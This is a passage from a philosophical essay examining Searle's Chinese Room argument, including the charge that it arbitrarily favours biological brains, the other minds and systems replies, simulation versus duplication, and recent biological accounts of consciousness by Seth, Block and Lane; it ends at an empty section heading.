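The argument is stronger in some ways if it is about consciousness from the start. Hauser objected that the operator might understand Chinese without realising it, but it is much harder to suppose that he vividly experiences understanding Chinese without realising it. Adding a camera and legs does not obviously answer this version of the argument either. Harnad, who thinks that symbols need connections with the world, concluded in 2012 that even a robot with such connections would lack the feeling of understanding. Appealing to Fodor's laws or Dretske's histories does not answer it, because these are theories of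 what a state is about, not of what it is like to be in it.

But the systems reply is as effective as before. The operator can report only his own experience, so his report doesn't settle whether running the program has produced a second conscious mind. David Cole illustrated this in 1984 by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would know that they were squirting chemicals at their neighbours, and would mistakenly dismiss the idea that this added up to someone who understood English.

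The premise about syntax also loses its support if the argument is about consciousness. Two machines can run the same program while their symbols differ in causal content, because one is in a restaurant and the other is at a station. But there is no uncontroversial pair of systems that run the same program, only one of which is conscious. Searle can offer only the room and a person who understands Chinese, and he and his opponents disagree about whether the room contains any consciousness.

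The version about consciousness has a further problem. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and Dennett quotes Searle's remark that a robot able to function in the world "might be a total zombie". If understanding requires consciousness, a zombie could write excellent books in Chinese without understanding a word of them, and nobody could ever find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that natural selection could not have favoured conscious creatures over zombies, since zombies would escape from predators and find mates just as well. This last point is weak, because evolution can produce one way of doing a job even if another would have worked equally well, as it gave birds feathered wings and bats wings of skin. But the general complaint has some force, because people judge whether toddlers and dogs understand words by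 how they respond, without first asking what it is like to be a toddler or a dog.

### The strongest version, and where the material comes in

Searle's argument is strongest if it is about meaning and meaning depends at least partly on causes outside the machine. The premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics then has support that does not rely on the operator. Fodor, who disagreed with Searle about robots, accepted the conclusion about programs. But on this reading the argument establishes very little. It refutes the view that a program is enough for meaning wherever and however it runs, but gives no reason to deny that a computer with a camera could have meaningful states.

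Searle must appeal to original intentionality or to consciousness to exclude the robot as well. If original intentionality comes from causal connections or from a history of learning, a robot could have it. If it comes from consciousness, Searle has to show that the robot is not conscious, and his only support is the judgement that nothing in the room or the robot's head could be conscious. The argument about consciousness would exclude the most machines, but it has the weakest support.

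These versions also differ in what they imply about brains. The claim that running a program is not enough for understanding cannot favour one material over another, because it applies to neurons as well as transistors. If a woman's brain runs a program for Chinese, that alone does not make her understand Chinese.

A robot could run the same program as she does, have the same causal connections with hamburgers and have learned about them in the same way. Searle's claim about syntax gives him no reason to say that she understands the word "hamburger" and the robot does not. He needs some other difference between them, but their program, causal connections, history and behaviour are all the same. He could say that she is conscious and the robot is not, but he would then need to explain how he knows this about the robot. He can appeal only to what she is made of and the powers this gives her.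 In 1980 he said that, as far as anyone knows, he can understand English because he is a certain sort of organism with a certain biological structure. In 2010 he wrote that a description of a program leaves out the "biologically specific powers of the brain". Of his claims in these arguments, only the one about syntax is neutral about material. To justify his verdict on the robot, he needs a reason for thinking that the biology matters.

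## The charge that the argument arbitrarily favours biological systems

Searle needs a reason for saying that a Chinese-speaking woman understands the word "hamburger" but a robot with the same program, history and behaviour does not, and many critics think he has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accuse him of "substance chauvinism" because he holds that brains understand but that silicon systems with comparable abilities to process information could not, even in principle.

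The charge combines several complaints. Some critics say that Searle treats one material as special without saying what is special about it. Some say that he accepts behaviour as evidence of understanding in people but rejects it in machines. Others say that brains would fail the test he sets for computers, because neurons, like the operator in the room, don't understand what they process. Searle answers each complaint differently, and some answers are much better than others.

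### Chauvinism and liberalism

Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) introduced this sense of the word "chauvinism". Block calls a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies minds to systems that have them, and liberal if it grants minds to systems that lack them. The theory that pain is the firing of a certain type of nerve fibre is chauvinist if an extraterrestrial with no nerve fibres can be in pain. Block also imagined the people of China telephoning one another in place of neurons. If the nation could have a state with the right pattern of causes and effects and feel nothing, then the theory that pain is any state with that pattern is liberal. Block thought that functionalists were prone to liberalism, and that people who identify mental states with brain states were prone to chauvinism.

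When Searle rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs, he was in effect objecting to what Block calls liberalism, while Searle's critics accuse him of what Block calls chauvinism. Block's terms can't settle who is right, because nobody can apply them without already knowing which systems have minds. To prove the charge of chauvinism, a critic would have to show that some actual or possible machine understands and that Searle's view excludes it.

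Searle's critics can show that he is being arbitrary without proving that any computer understands. They need to show only that his reasons are bad or missing, since he might be right that no computer understands and still have no good reason for saying so. A customs officer who searches only red cars, for example, might happen to catch every smuggler, but he would still have no good reason for his choice.

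### Which stuff is the right stuff?

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised the objection about material in a comment published with Searle's 1980 article. Searle had dismissed stones, toilet paper and water pipes as the wrong kind of stuff. Pylyshyn asked what the right kind was, and offered candidates that included groups of neurons, protoplasm, protein molecules, carbon and hydrogen atoms, and elementary particles. He said that whichever level Searle named, someone could simulate it with the wrong kind of stuff. He added that brain cells, like water pipes, do not refer to anything.

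The point about simulation need not trouble Searle, who denies that simulating a process is enough to reproduce its effects. The question about levels is harder for him to answer. Elementary particles are the same in brains as in water pipes, and toilet paper contains plenty of carbon and hydrogen, so neither the particles nor these elements can make the difference. A group of neurons differs from a heap of neurons in its organisation, but organisation is what functionalists think matters. Searle needs something that depends on more than organisation and is not common to all matter. Pylyshyn allowed that two systems with the same functional description might differ in finer physical detail, but he complained that Searle gave no argument that the ability to refer to things depends on such a detail.

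Pylyshyn also thought Searle's own example counted against him. The operator is made of exactly the material Searle favours, yet Searle says the operator does not understand Chinese. Pylyshyn concluded that the material could not be what matters. This goes too far, because the right material might be necessary without being sufficient. Searle makes the same observation about the operator, who "has the right kind of stuff for intentionality" but gains no more intentionality by memorising the program.

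Pylyshyn's observation shows that the negative half of Searle's position does not favour biology. Searle put a human being in the room and said that the program added nothing to what a human brain could already do. If he had described a room full of transistors, we might suspect him of prejudice against transistors. Any favouritism must lie in what he says about the powers of brains, or in his verdicts on particular machines.

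The philosopher Richard Rorty, in his commentary on Searle's 1980 article, thought the arbitrariness lay in Searle's appeal to the brain's special powers. He compared Searle to a Catholic theologian defending transubstantiation, the doctrine that the bread and wine at Mass become the body and blood of Christ while looking and tasting as they did before. A more liberal theologian might say that an Anglican service is just as good if it plays the same part in believers' lives. The orthodox theologian replies that the Anglican bread lacks the special power, although nobody could discover this by examining it. Rorty thought that Searle, too, claimed to know in advance that nothing without the brain's special powers could have a mind. He predicted that whenever scientists produced a new model of the brain, Searle would be able to say that they had found only another formal pattern, and the powers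 would become even harder to detect.

The comparison with the Mass is unfair in one respect, because no one there can taste a change in the bread, whereas the operator can tell that he understands the English story and not the Chinese one. He therefore has some evidence of a difference that people outside the room cannot detect. Rorty's prediction about research is harder to dismiss, because Searle does not say what scientists would have to find in the brain to convince him that it was more than a formal pattern.

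### Martians, silicon and water pipes

In his 1980 article, Searle allowed that Martians might have minds, and in 1990 he allowed that machines made of silicon might think. He therefore does not define a mind as something made of neurons, and critics who say that he excludes silicon even in principle have misread him.

The misreading is understandable, because Searle wrote in the same 1980 article that intentionality is as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on the "specific biochemistry of its origins". If it depended on the specific biochemistry of human brains, Martians with a different biochemistry would not have it. But Searle called the dependence only likely, so this is consistent with his remark about Martians. He may think that biochemistry probably matters and that more than one biochemistry could produce intentionality.

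The phrase "wrong kind of stuff" is harder to read charitably. Searle explains that only something with the same causal powers as brains can have intentionality, so he objects to water pipes because they lack those powers, not because they aren't alive. But he treats the question about Martians as empirical, while he answers the question about water pipes without any investigation. Perhaps he thought the answer was too obvious to need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a science fiction story, cited by Steven Pinker, that illustrates the risk of relying on such impressions. Aliens with a very different anatomy discover that human heads are full of meat, and wrongly refuse to believe that humans really think. Searle may still be right about water pipes, but he needs a better reason than how unpromising they seem.

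The psychologist John Marshall, another commentator, thought Searle had conceded the whole dispute by admitting that other chemistries might produce minds. Marshall asked how Searle would know that he had built a mind out of silicon. Searle would need a description of what the silicon mind and a human mind had in common, and it would have to be abstract because the two would be made of different materials. Functionalists believe they already offer such a description.

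Searle can agree that the description would be abstract but deny that it would be a program. Two drugs may lower blood pressure through different chemical reactions, but running a computer program that goes through the steps of either reaction would not lower a patient's blood pressure. However, doctors can measure blood pressure whichever drug a patient has taken, whereas Searle has no way to measure understanding in a silicon brain. He can consistently say that some other materials might have the brain's power and others might not, but he cannot tell which.

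### Who is making the exception?

Searle thought his opponents were the ones making an arbitrary exception. In his reply to the commentators, he pointed out that defenders of strong AI treat cognition as the only known biological process that is completely independent of its chemistry, unlike cell division or digestion. He also accused them of a hidden dualism, though one without Descartes's immaterial souls. They think that the brain is only one of indefinitely many things that could run the mind's program, and that its physical properties therefore have no essential connection with the mind. He was surprised that many AI researchers were shocked by his idea that mental phenomena might depend on the physics and chemistry of brains.

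Searle's comparison of thought to making milk is a good answer to anyone who thinks it absurd or superstitious to give biochemistry a role in thought, but it does not show that biochemistry has one. A computer scientist who commented on the article compared Searle to someone in antiquity who had seen only birds and insects fly and concluded that nothing inorganic could. Flight was a biological phenomenon until people built aircraft. The dispute is over whether thought is more like flight or more like making milk, and calling thought biological does not settle it. Searle's charge that strong AI is a form of dualism is weaker still, because something can be made of different materials without being immaterial, as a doorstop can be wood or iron.

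In the dispute over whether material matters, the Stanford Encyclopedia cites Richard Sharvy's *It Ain't the Meat, It's the Motion* (1983) as a criticism of Searle and J. Christopher Maloney's *The Right Stuff* (1987) as a defence. Searle could accept Sharvy's title, taken literally, because he thinks understanding depends on what the brain does as well as what it is made of. He says only that the brain's structure can produce understanding "under certain conditions", and the brain of someone who has just died contains the right material but understands nothing. He disagrees with functionalists when they say that anything going through the same steps, in whatever material, would also produce understanding.

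### A defender of strong AI who favours brains

In a passage that Daniel Dennett quotes in *Fast Thinking*, Searle attributes to strong AI an "antibiological claim", that people who study the mind can ignore the details of how brains work. Dennett answers that defenders of strong AI can accept that those details matter in at least one way, since neurons might be the only hardware fast enough for intelligence in the real world.

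Dennett separates two claims that readers easily confuse. One is Searle's claim that no program by itself could produce what a brain produces, namely mental phenomena with intentional content. The other is that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the swift, intelligent activity of a normal human being. Searle confirmed to Dennett in correspondence that he was not claiming the latter. His argument allows for a computer that does everything people do, provided that its program is not what gives it a mind.

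Dennett, who defends strong AI, takes the claim about swift, intelligent activity more seriously than Searle does. He is not convinced of it, but he thinks it would be foolish to bet against it, and he calls it empirically unlikely that the right sorts of programs will run on anything except organic human brains. He argues that a brain does an enormous number of things at once, and that a computer doing them one at a time would be far too slow, so it would have to work in parallel too. Dennett cites an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a hundred thousand times as many as the parallel computers of the 1980s. Supercomputers have since passed this figure, but Dennett suspected that it might be much too low.

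Dennett supposed that each neuron might be a tiny computer that used its enzymes and other large molecules to compute when to fire. A microchip that modelled those molecules would be larger than the molecules themselves, and so might not keep up with them. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás objected that a neuron could not benefit from the speed of its molecules, because their effects would have to spread through the cell by slow diffusion. Dennett concluded that this argument was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

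Even if Dennett's argument fails, it shows how someone could favour biology without being arbitrary. He names a property, speed, that living tissue might have and chips might lack, and explains why an intelligent creature would need it. Engineers could prove him wrong by building a fast enough chip. The power to produce intentional states, which Searle attributes to brains, might make no difference to anything a creature does, so engineers could not test a chip for it in the same way.

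The charge that Searle arbitrarily favours biological material therefore fails against his claim about programs, and it misrepresents his view of Martians and silicon. It does succeed against his remark about stones and water pipes. He could defend that remark only by identifying the powers they lack.

### How anyone knows that anyone understands

At Yale, Searle met an objection about evidence, which he called the other minds reply. According to this reply, people know that others understand Chinese only from their behaviour. A computer could in principle pass the same behavioural tests, so anyone who credits people with understanding on this evidence must also credit the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as close to Turing's own position, since he designed his test to prevent a machine's physical character from prejudicing the judges. It also notes a much older version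 of the idea in Descartes, who thought speech was enough to show that a creature had a mind.

Searle thought the objection deserved only a short reply. He said he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that it cannot be just a computation and its output, because these can exist without the mental state. He added that it is no use to "feign anesthesia", or pretend not to know that thoughts exist. Psychologists assume that minds exist and that people can know about them, just as physicists do with physical objects.

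Searle's short answer to the other minds reply is a good defence of his claim about programs. Suppose a doctor diagnoses malaria from a fever alone. Malaria is still not the same thing as a fever, because other illnesses cause fevers too. Likewise, fluent Chinese may be the only evidence that a stranger understands the language, but understanding is more than fluency. However, if the doctor diagnoses malaria in one patient and refuses to diagnose it in another with the same fever, she has to give a reason. According to the other minds reply, Searle also has to give a reason for attributing understanding to a fluent person but not to an equally fluent machine. His short answer does not give one.

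Searle does supply one in his answer to the combination reply. Its defenders imagine a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull, running a program modelled on all the synapses of a human brain, and behaving in every way like a person. Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we found out that a man inside was shuffling meaningless symbols by rule, we would regard the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". In the medical case, this is like finding out that the second patient has taken a drug that causes fevers, so the doctor no longer needs malaria to explain his temperature.

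Searle would at first accept the same behaviour as evidence of a mind in a robot as in a person. He would change his view of the robot because of what he learned about how it works, not because it is made of metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he would presumably have to do so even if he discovered that his wife of many years was a robot.

A behaviourist who commented on the 1980 article complained that this makes "thought" a name for our ignorance, since the robot counts as thinking only until we find out how it works. If neuroscientists explained everything people do by the workings of their brains, we would have to stop crediting people with thoughts as well. Searle would reply that neurons do not compete with thoughts as explanations, because neurons cause thoughts. That is surely right, but it means that a complete mechanical explanation of someone's behaviour does not always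 exclude a mind, and Searle has to say why it would do so in the robot. The room shows at most that running the program does not guarantee understanding. It leaves open whether the hardware that runs the program also produces some. Learning about the program may mean that the robot's fluency is no longer good evidence of understanding, but it does not show that the robot lacks understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because engineers can inspect a machine more directly than anyone can inspect a human mind. They held that understanding a word requires an "intension", roughly a criterion for picking out the things the word applies to. They claimed to find intensions in three AI programs, which had learned to associate words with things they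 detected through sensors. Their conclusion would follow if having an intension were all there is to understanding. Searle would say that this mechanism, too, might work without any understanding.

### Dogs, ducks and visitors from space

Searle's remarks about animals are better evidence of bias. He says people find it natural to credit apes, monkeys and dogs with intentionality because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they "are made of similar stuff to ourselves", with eyes, a nose and skin. Pylyshyn called intuitions based on such resemblance "anthropocentric chauvinism" and said they could not be the foundation of a science of cognition.

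Marshall agreed that it would take intricate reasoning and subtle experiments to show that a chimpanzee has intentional states, and that its looking quite like us was weak evidence. He recalled that Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, had denied that animals know whether they are perceiving a sound or a colour. Mersenne compared them to the wheels of a clock, which have to follow the weight or spring that drives them. In Marshall's modern terms, Mersenne credited animals with syntax but no semantics. So people once confidently made the same judgement about dogs that Searle makes about computers, even though they could see that dogs had eyes and noses. Marshall also described the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in the eighteenth century. Vaucanson refused to cover it with feathers because he wanted people to see how it worked, not admire its resemblance to a duck.

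Marshall is right that a nose proves little, since anyone can put one on a robot. But Searle could have chosen better examples. Dogs have neurons much like ours, inherited from ancestors we share, and each of us knows from our own case that a brain of this general kind can produce thoughts. Similarity of material is therefore good evidence that dogs think, and using it is not chauvinist.

It would be a mistake to treat a difference in material as evidence that something lacks thoughts. Someone who falls ill after eating a mushroom has good reason to think that others of the same species are poisonous, but no reason to think that a different species is safe. Similarly, a dog's brain gives us a reason to credit the dog with thoughts. We don't have that reason in the case of a computer, so we lack one of the two kinds of evidence that it thinks, but this isn't evidence that it doesn't.

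Searle's willingness to accept that Martians could understand makes this clearer. Suppose they arrive, learn English, and argue with us about novels. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks what would justify us in crediting them with understanding if sharing our biology is what counts. A brain scan would not help much, because if it revealed crystals where we have neurons, nobody would know whether crystals had the right causal powers. Searle also could not reject the Martians because their crystals ran a program, since he thinks that our brains run programs too. He would have to judge them by their behaviour, and he would then need some reason other than material for not judging a computer in the same way.

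Searle has a reason for treating alien visitors and computers differently, though he does not state it in quite this form. The visitors' conversation would be good evidence of understanding because we would have no better explanation for it. People who write a program to pass the Turing test design it to talk as if it understood, so we would expect it to talk that way whether or not it understood. For the same reason, an actor's tears are weaker evidence of grief than a stranger's. The distinction depends on where the behaviour comes from, not on biology. The same doubt would apply to a trained parrot but not to a silicon creature that had evolved on another planet.

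The complaint about evidence thus partly succeeds. Searle can defend his doubt that a computer's fluency shows understanding without appealing to biology. But he also says that the computer's understanding is "zero", and on the evidence he gives, he should say only that he does not know whether it understands.

### Neurons do not understand English either

Other critics argue that Searle's reasoning would deny understanding to brains as well. The futurist Ray Kurzweil says that one could turn the argument round, because a brain succeeds by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters and by other mechanisms that are meaningless in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which reports this, attributes a similar point to Paul and Patricia Churchland, that no neuron in a person's brain understands English although the whole brain does. The argument has roughly these steps:

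1. The operator handles symbols without knowing what they mean, and Searle infers that nothing in the room understands Chinese.
2. Neurons respond to chemicals without knowing what anything means.
3. If Searle's inference is good, it is equally good to infer that nothing in a brain understands anything.
4. But people do understand things, and they do so by means of their brains.
5. Therefore Searle's inference is bad.

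David Cole imagines conscious neurons that dismiss the idea that their work adds up to someone who understands English. His story removes a difference to which one might object, that a neuron, unlike the operator, has no point of view from which to report that it understands nothing. In one variation, the neurons think only in Chinese but could still produce a man who understands English and no Chinese, so what the parts understand need not match what the whole understands.

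Searle replies that we know brains produce minds, and that any study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs. We already know that people understand English without examining their neurons, but we have no such knowledge about the room.

Searle's reply that we know brains understand justifies treating brains and the room differently, but it does not repair his inference from the operator's ignorance to the room's. Suppose we have two radios, made of parts that cannot play music alone, and have heard only one of them play. We know that one works, so the silence of the parts is no reason to think the other is broken. Likewise, Searle can say that we lack the evidence for the room that we have for brains, but he cannot count the operator's ignorance as evidence that the room understands nothing. Critics can use the fact he cites, that brains understand, to show that ignorant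 parts can make up a whole that understands.

One real difference Searle can point to is that the operator who memorises the rules does all the work himself, whereas no neuron does all the work of a brain. But this brings back the systems reply, and his answer to that reply relies on the unsupported principle that no part of a person can understand what the person does not.

The critics' comparison with neurons shows that a system can understand even though its parts do not, but it does not show that the room understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the Churchlands themselves agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, because they think it uses the wrong kind of computation. In their view, the brain works as a network that transforms one large set of numbers into another, rather than by applying rules to strings of symbols. They see no reason why a machine of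 that kind should not understand.

### Do brains and computers do the same thing?

Another argument for equal treatment is that brains and computers do the same thing, so it seems unfair to say that only brains can understand. Many cognitive scientists would agree that they do the same thing, because both process information. Margaret Boden, for example, held that the brain's biochemistry matters to psychology only because it supports functions that carry information. Fires and rainstorms do not seem to process information, which would explain why a simulated thinker might think even though a simulated fire burns nothing.

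Searle replies with a dilemma about what "information processing" means. When people do arithmetic or answer questions about a story, their information processing involves intentionality, because they are thinking about numbers or hamburgers. If the phrase means this, he says, a computer does not process information. It only handles symbols that its programmers and users take to stand for things. If the phrase does not imply intentionality, a computer does process information, but only as typewriters, stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes do. Each takes something in, transforms it and puts something out, and an observer can call the input and output "information". In either sense, the phrase does not establish a similarity between brains and computers that would oblige us to treat them alike.

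Searle is right that the phrase "information processing" can't settle the question by itself, and that critics often shift from one meaning to the other. But each half of his dilemma relies on a claim he has to defend elsewhere. When he says that computers do not process information in the sense that involves intentionality, he assumes the conclusion of the Chinese Room argument. When he compares them to hurricanes, he assumes that observers decide what counts as information, and hence that there is no deeper difference between a computer running a complicated program and a storm.

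Dretske's work suggests a third meaning that Searle leaves out. A tree's rings carry information about its age because their number depends on its age, whether or not anyone counts them. In this sense, a state of a robot's camera can carry information about a hamburger just as a state of a woman's retina can. This similarity doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, though it doesn't imply that the robot understands anything. The robot may also resemble her in how it stores the information, combines it with what it has learned, and uses it to decide what to say.

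Searle can still reply that trees carry information without understanding anything. A critic will answer that understanding depends on the complicated use that the woman and the robot both make of information. That may be true, but it is functionalism, the theory Searle disputes, and the critic can't accuse him of prejudice merely for rejecting it. If functionalism is right, the woman and the robot are alike in every way that matters, and Searle is wrong about the robot. Otherwise, her brain must do something else that the robot's computer may not do, and Searle has yet to say what that is.

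## What the brain's causal powers could be

Preferring brains to computers isn't arbitrary if brains have something that minds need and computers might lack. Searle called this the brain's "causal powers" but never identified what they were. Later writers have suggested the electrical and chemical signals in brains, the metabolism of living cells, and the way organisms maintain themselves. Whether any of these would help Searle depends on what he meant by "causal powers", a phrase he used in two senses.

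### Biological naturalism

Searle's theory of mind, which he named biological naturalism, holds that brain processes cause mental states and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. Whitmer's *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain* quotes a summary in which Searle wrote that mental states are "caused by and realized in the structure of the brain". The hardness of ice is a similar case. Ice is hard because its molecules hold one another in place, and the hardness is a feature of the ice rather than a separate substance that the molecules give off.

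Searle's comparison of thought with lactation misled some readers. Zenon Pylyshyn asked whether Searle took intentionality to be a substance that the brain secretes, which chemists might test for in samples of brain tissue. Searle answered that he thought of intentionality as states, processes and events in the brain, not as a fluid.

Searle also located the brain's powers entirely inside the head. Someone who hallucinates a tree can have exactly the same experience as someone who sees one, if the right things happen in her brain. He inferred that the brain's operation, rather than the outside world's impact, determines what a mental state is about, at least in one important sense. He therefore can't say that a robot lacks understanding because it has had too little contact with hamburgers, and must locate the difference inside the robot's head.

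Biological naturalism does not restrict minds to living things. It would still be true if brains caused thoughts by some means that a machine could share. To deny that a particular machine has a mind, Searle has to add that it lacks the brain's causal powers.

### Two senses of "equal causal powers"

A gas flame can boil a pan of water. It is trivially true that anything else that boils the water must have a power equal to the flame's, in the sense that it must heat the water enough. An electric ring has that power, although it doesn't burn methane or use up oxygen as a flame does. The claim that only something with those further powers could boil water is substantial, but false.

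"Causal powers equal to the brain's" has the same ambiguity. It can mean enough power to produce a mind, or the particular powers by which brains produce one. Searle officially means the former, since he calls the requirement a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce intentionality. He later wrote, in a passage that Whitmer quotes, that a system with a different chemistry "would have to be able to cause what the brain causes". *The causal powers of the brain* (Searle 1990) has a subtitle that fits this sense, "The necessity of sufficiency". A defender of strong AI can also accept the requirement in this sense, because she thinks that the right program gives a computer the power to produce a mind.

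Searle moves from the trivial sense to the substantial one in his answer to the brain simulator reply. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had asked him to imagine a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story. Searle imagined a man producing the same pattern with water pipes by looking up which valves to turn. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation leaves out the brain's "causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states". Here the causal properties are the ability to produce a mind. In the next sentence he calls them "the relevant neurobiological causal properties". Water pipes have no neurobiological properties, but it doesn't follow that they can't produce intentional states, which is the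 claim the researchers disputed.

The same ambiguity affects Searle's answer to whether a machine could think. He says that only brains and other machines with the same causal powers could. In the trivial sense, this means that only machines able to produce thought can think. His answer sounds like a discovery about biology because he adds that intentionality probably depends on its biochemistry, as lactation does.

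Whitmer, who defends Searle, tries to make the substantial sense precise:

1. The human brain's causal powers are sufficient to give intentional states to anything that has them.
2. A non-human brain that uses those powers just as ours do will be in the same intentional states as ours.
3. To have those powers is to have parts that can work in the same way as the human brain's parts, or in an analogous way.
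4. The parts of the human brain affect one another through biochemical electrical currents.
5. Therefore another brain will have the same intentional states only if its parts interact electrically in an analogous way.

Whitmer's conclusion doesn't follow, because he starts from what is sufficient for a mind and ends with what is necessary. A gas flame is sufficient to boil water, but water also boils without one. He could add the premise that anything with a mind must have powers equal to the brain's. That is trivially true if "equal powers" means enough power to produce a mind, but by his third step it means similar mechanisms. In that sense, the added premise would be the claim he needs to prove.

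Searle was more careful in his reply to Pylyshyn. He said that once we see that a program doesn't guarantee a mind, which systems have minds becomes an empirical question. He thought that water pipes and toilet paper evidently lack the necessary powers, but he called this an empirical claim. He also thought that experiments might show whether surgeons could repair a damaged brain with silicon. This is the best version of his position, but it requires evidence. We can rule out boiling water with an ice cube because we know that boiling takes heat, but nobody knows which of the brain's powers are needed for understanding.

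### Milk, storms and sums

Searle tries to rule out computer simulations without identifying the brain's causal powers. He points out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or simulations of lactation and photosynthesis to produce milk and sugar. He concludes that expecting a simulation of understanding to understand confuses simulation with duplication. He adds that love and pain are no harder or easier to simulate than thought, since a program only needs to turn the right inputs into the right outputs.

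These comparisons show that simulating a process doesn't always produce its effects, but they don't show that it never does. A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated calculator does add and multiply. Similarly, people can play old Atari games on a program that simulates the console.

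Pylyshyn explained that milk is a poor comparison because it is a substance whose essential properties are physical and chemical. Anything with the right composition would be milk, however it was made. He saw no reason to think that the ability to refer to things was like this. Searle answered that intentionality isn't a fluid, but that doesn't settle the matter, because some processes also require particular physical effects. Nothing counts as digestion, for example, unless it breaks down food. We still have to ask whether understanding requires such effects or only the right pattern of steps, as adding seems to.

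David Chalmers introduced the term *organisational invariant* for a property that depends only on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. If two systems have the same pattern, either both have the property or neither does, whatever they are made of. A simulation that reproduces the pattern will therefore have all the organisational invariants of the original, but it need not have any of the original's other properties.

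| Example | What it requires | Will reproducing the pattern do? |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Certain fats, proteins and sugars | No |
| Digestion | Breaking down food | No |
| Pumping blood | Moving blood | No |
| Adding | Suitable steps from numbers to their sum | Yes |
| Playing chess | Choosing moves in answer to an opponent's | Yes |
| Understanding Chinese | Disputed | Disputed |

(Searle would say that a computer adds or plays chess only relative to the people who use it.)

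Searle's most useful example is pumping blood. A plastic pump can do the work of a heart, so the material can vary widely, but a perfect simulation of a heart on a laptop doesn't move any blood. If understanding is like this, Searle can consistently allow that a silicon brain might understand and deny that a simulated brain would. He made a similar point in reply to one of his commentators, saying that a "simulation" will have the original's effects if it reproduces the causes at a low enough level and doesn't merely describe them. But we know that a heart has to move blood, whereas Searle hasn't said what a simulated brain would fail to do that a real brain does when it understands a story.

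A property can also depend on more than a system's internal organisation without depending on biology. On causal theories of meaning, for example, the pattern inside a robot is not enough to make one of its symbols mean "hamburger". The symbol also needs a causal link to hamburgers, which does not require a brain chemical.

The computer scientist Robert Wilensky, commenting on Searle's article, agreed that the dispute depends on what sort of thing understanding is. If understanding is inherently physical, like rain, a simulation that preserves only its logical properties will not understand, but if it is a logical or symbolic activity, the simulation will. Wilensky favoured the second view, because most people could be fooled into thinking that a simulation understood, while nobody would think that simulated photosynthesis had made sugar. But people can check for sugar by looking or tasting,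 so they may be easier to fool about understanding only because it is harder to detect.

Some philosophers reply to the storm example that simulated people in the storm would feel wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, answers that this assumes that computation is enough for experience. He is right, but the dry computer room shows only that the simulation produces no real water, so we can't infer from it that the simulation contains no experience either.

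### Roles and the things that play them

Seth's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, as Searle's had in 1980. Seth uses the name "biological naturalism" for a stronger claim than Searle's, that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Unlike Searle's theory, Seth's rules out a conscious machine that isn't alive, but he leaves open whether there could be living things without carbon.

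Seth is concerned with consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation may really be intelligent. If he is right, a computer might be intelligent without feeling anything. Such a computer would lack understanding only if understanding requires consciousness. Searle believed that it does, but he did not argue for this in 1980.

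In 1978, Ned Block challenged functionalists with a thought experiment about whether a nation of telephone callers could be conscious. His *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025) distinguishes a role from its realiser, the physical mechanism that plays it. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck, and its realiser in a particular glass is the structure of the material. Block argues that people who expect the right computation to produce consciousness are too quick to do so, since the biological mechanism that carries out the computation might matter as well. The podcast Mindscape introduces him as having long held that consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs.

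Block's distinction shows that a functionalist can't assume that whatever plays the brain's role will have all of the brain's properties. A china cup and a sheet of ice are both fragile, but only the ice melts in a warm room. But to exclude computers, someone has to identify which feature of the biological mechanism produces consciousness, as a chemist can explain why the ice melts.

### Electrical and chemical signals

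Neurons maintain a voltage across their outer membranes. They signal by brief changes in this voltage, called spikes, which usually cause them to release chemicals that affect other neurons. Computers run on electricity too, so electricity alone can't be the difference. Seth points to continuous electromagnetic fields, precise timing, and chemicals that spread freely through brain tissue. One such chemical, nitric oxide, passes straight through cell membranes instead of travelling only from one neuron to the next. Seth reports Rosa Cao's argument that a silicon substitute would have to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places.

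Continuous fields and precise timing matter to how a brain works in a way they don't to a computation. In Turing's sense of computation, only the order of the steps counts. Someone could pause a program for a week between two steps without changing the computation, whereas a brain depends on signals arriving at the right moment. A digital computer can approximate both features, but it isn't guaranteed to reproduce them exactly.

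It is harder to say why a mind should need them. The biochemist Nick Lane offers one answer. He thinks that feeling begins in bacteria. The voltage across a bacterium's membrane depends on its metabolism, and so reflects how well the organism is doing in its surroundings. Lane proposes that this gives even a single cell a crude signal of whether its situation is good or bad. In animals, the corresponding membranes are in mitochondria, the parts of cells that descend from bacteria and release energy from food. He suggests that their electromagnetic fields may influence neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields.

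If Lane is right about anaesthetics, the finding could still have another explanation. Mitochondria supply the energy for almost everything neurons do, so disrupting them might remove consciousness even if their fields have nothing to do with it. Similarly, a laptop stops playing chess when its battery is removed, although the battery only supplies power. Lane would need to show that consciousness disappears when the fields change, even though the neurons can otherwise function as before.

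### Metabolism and self-maintenance

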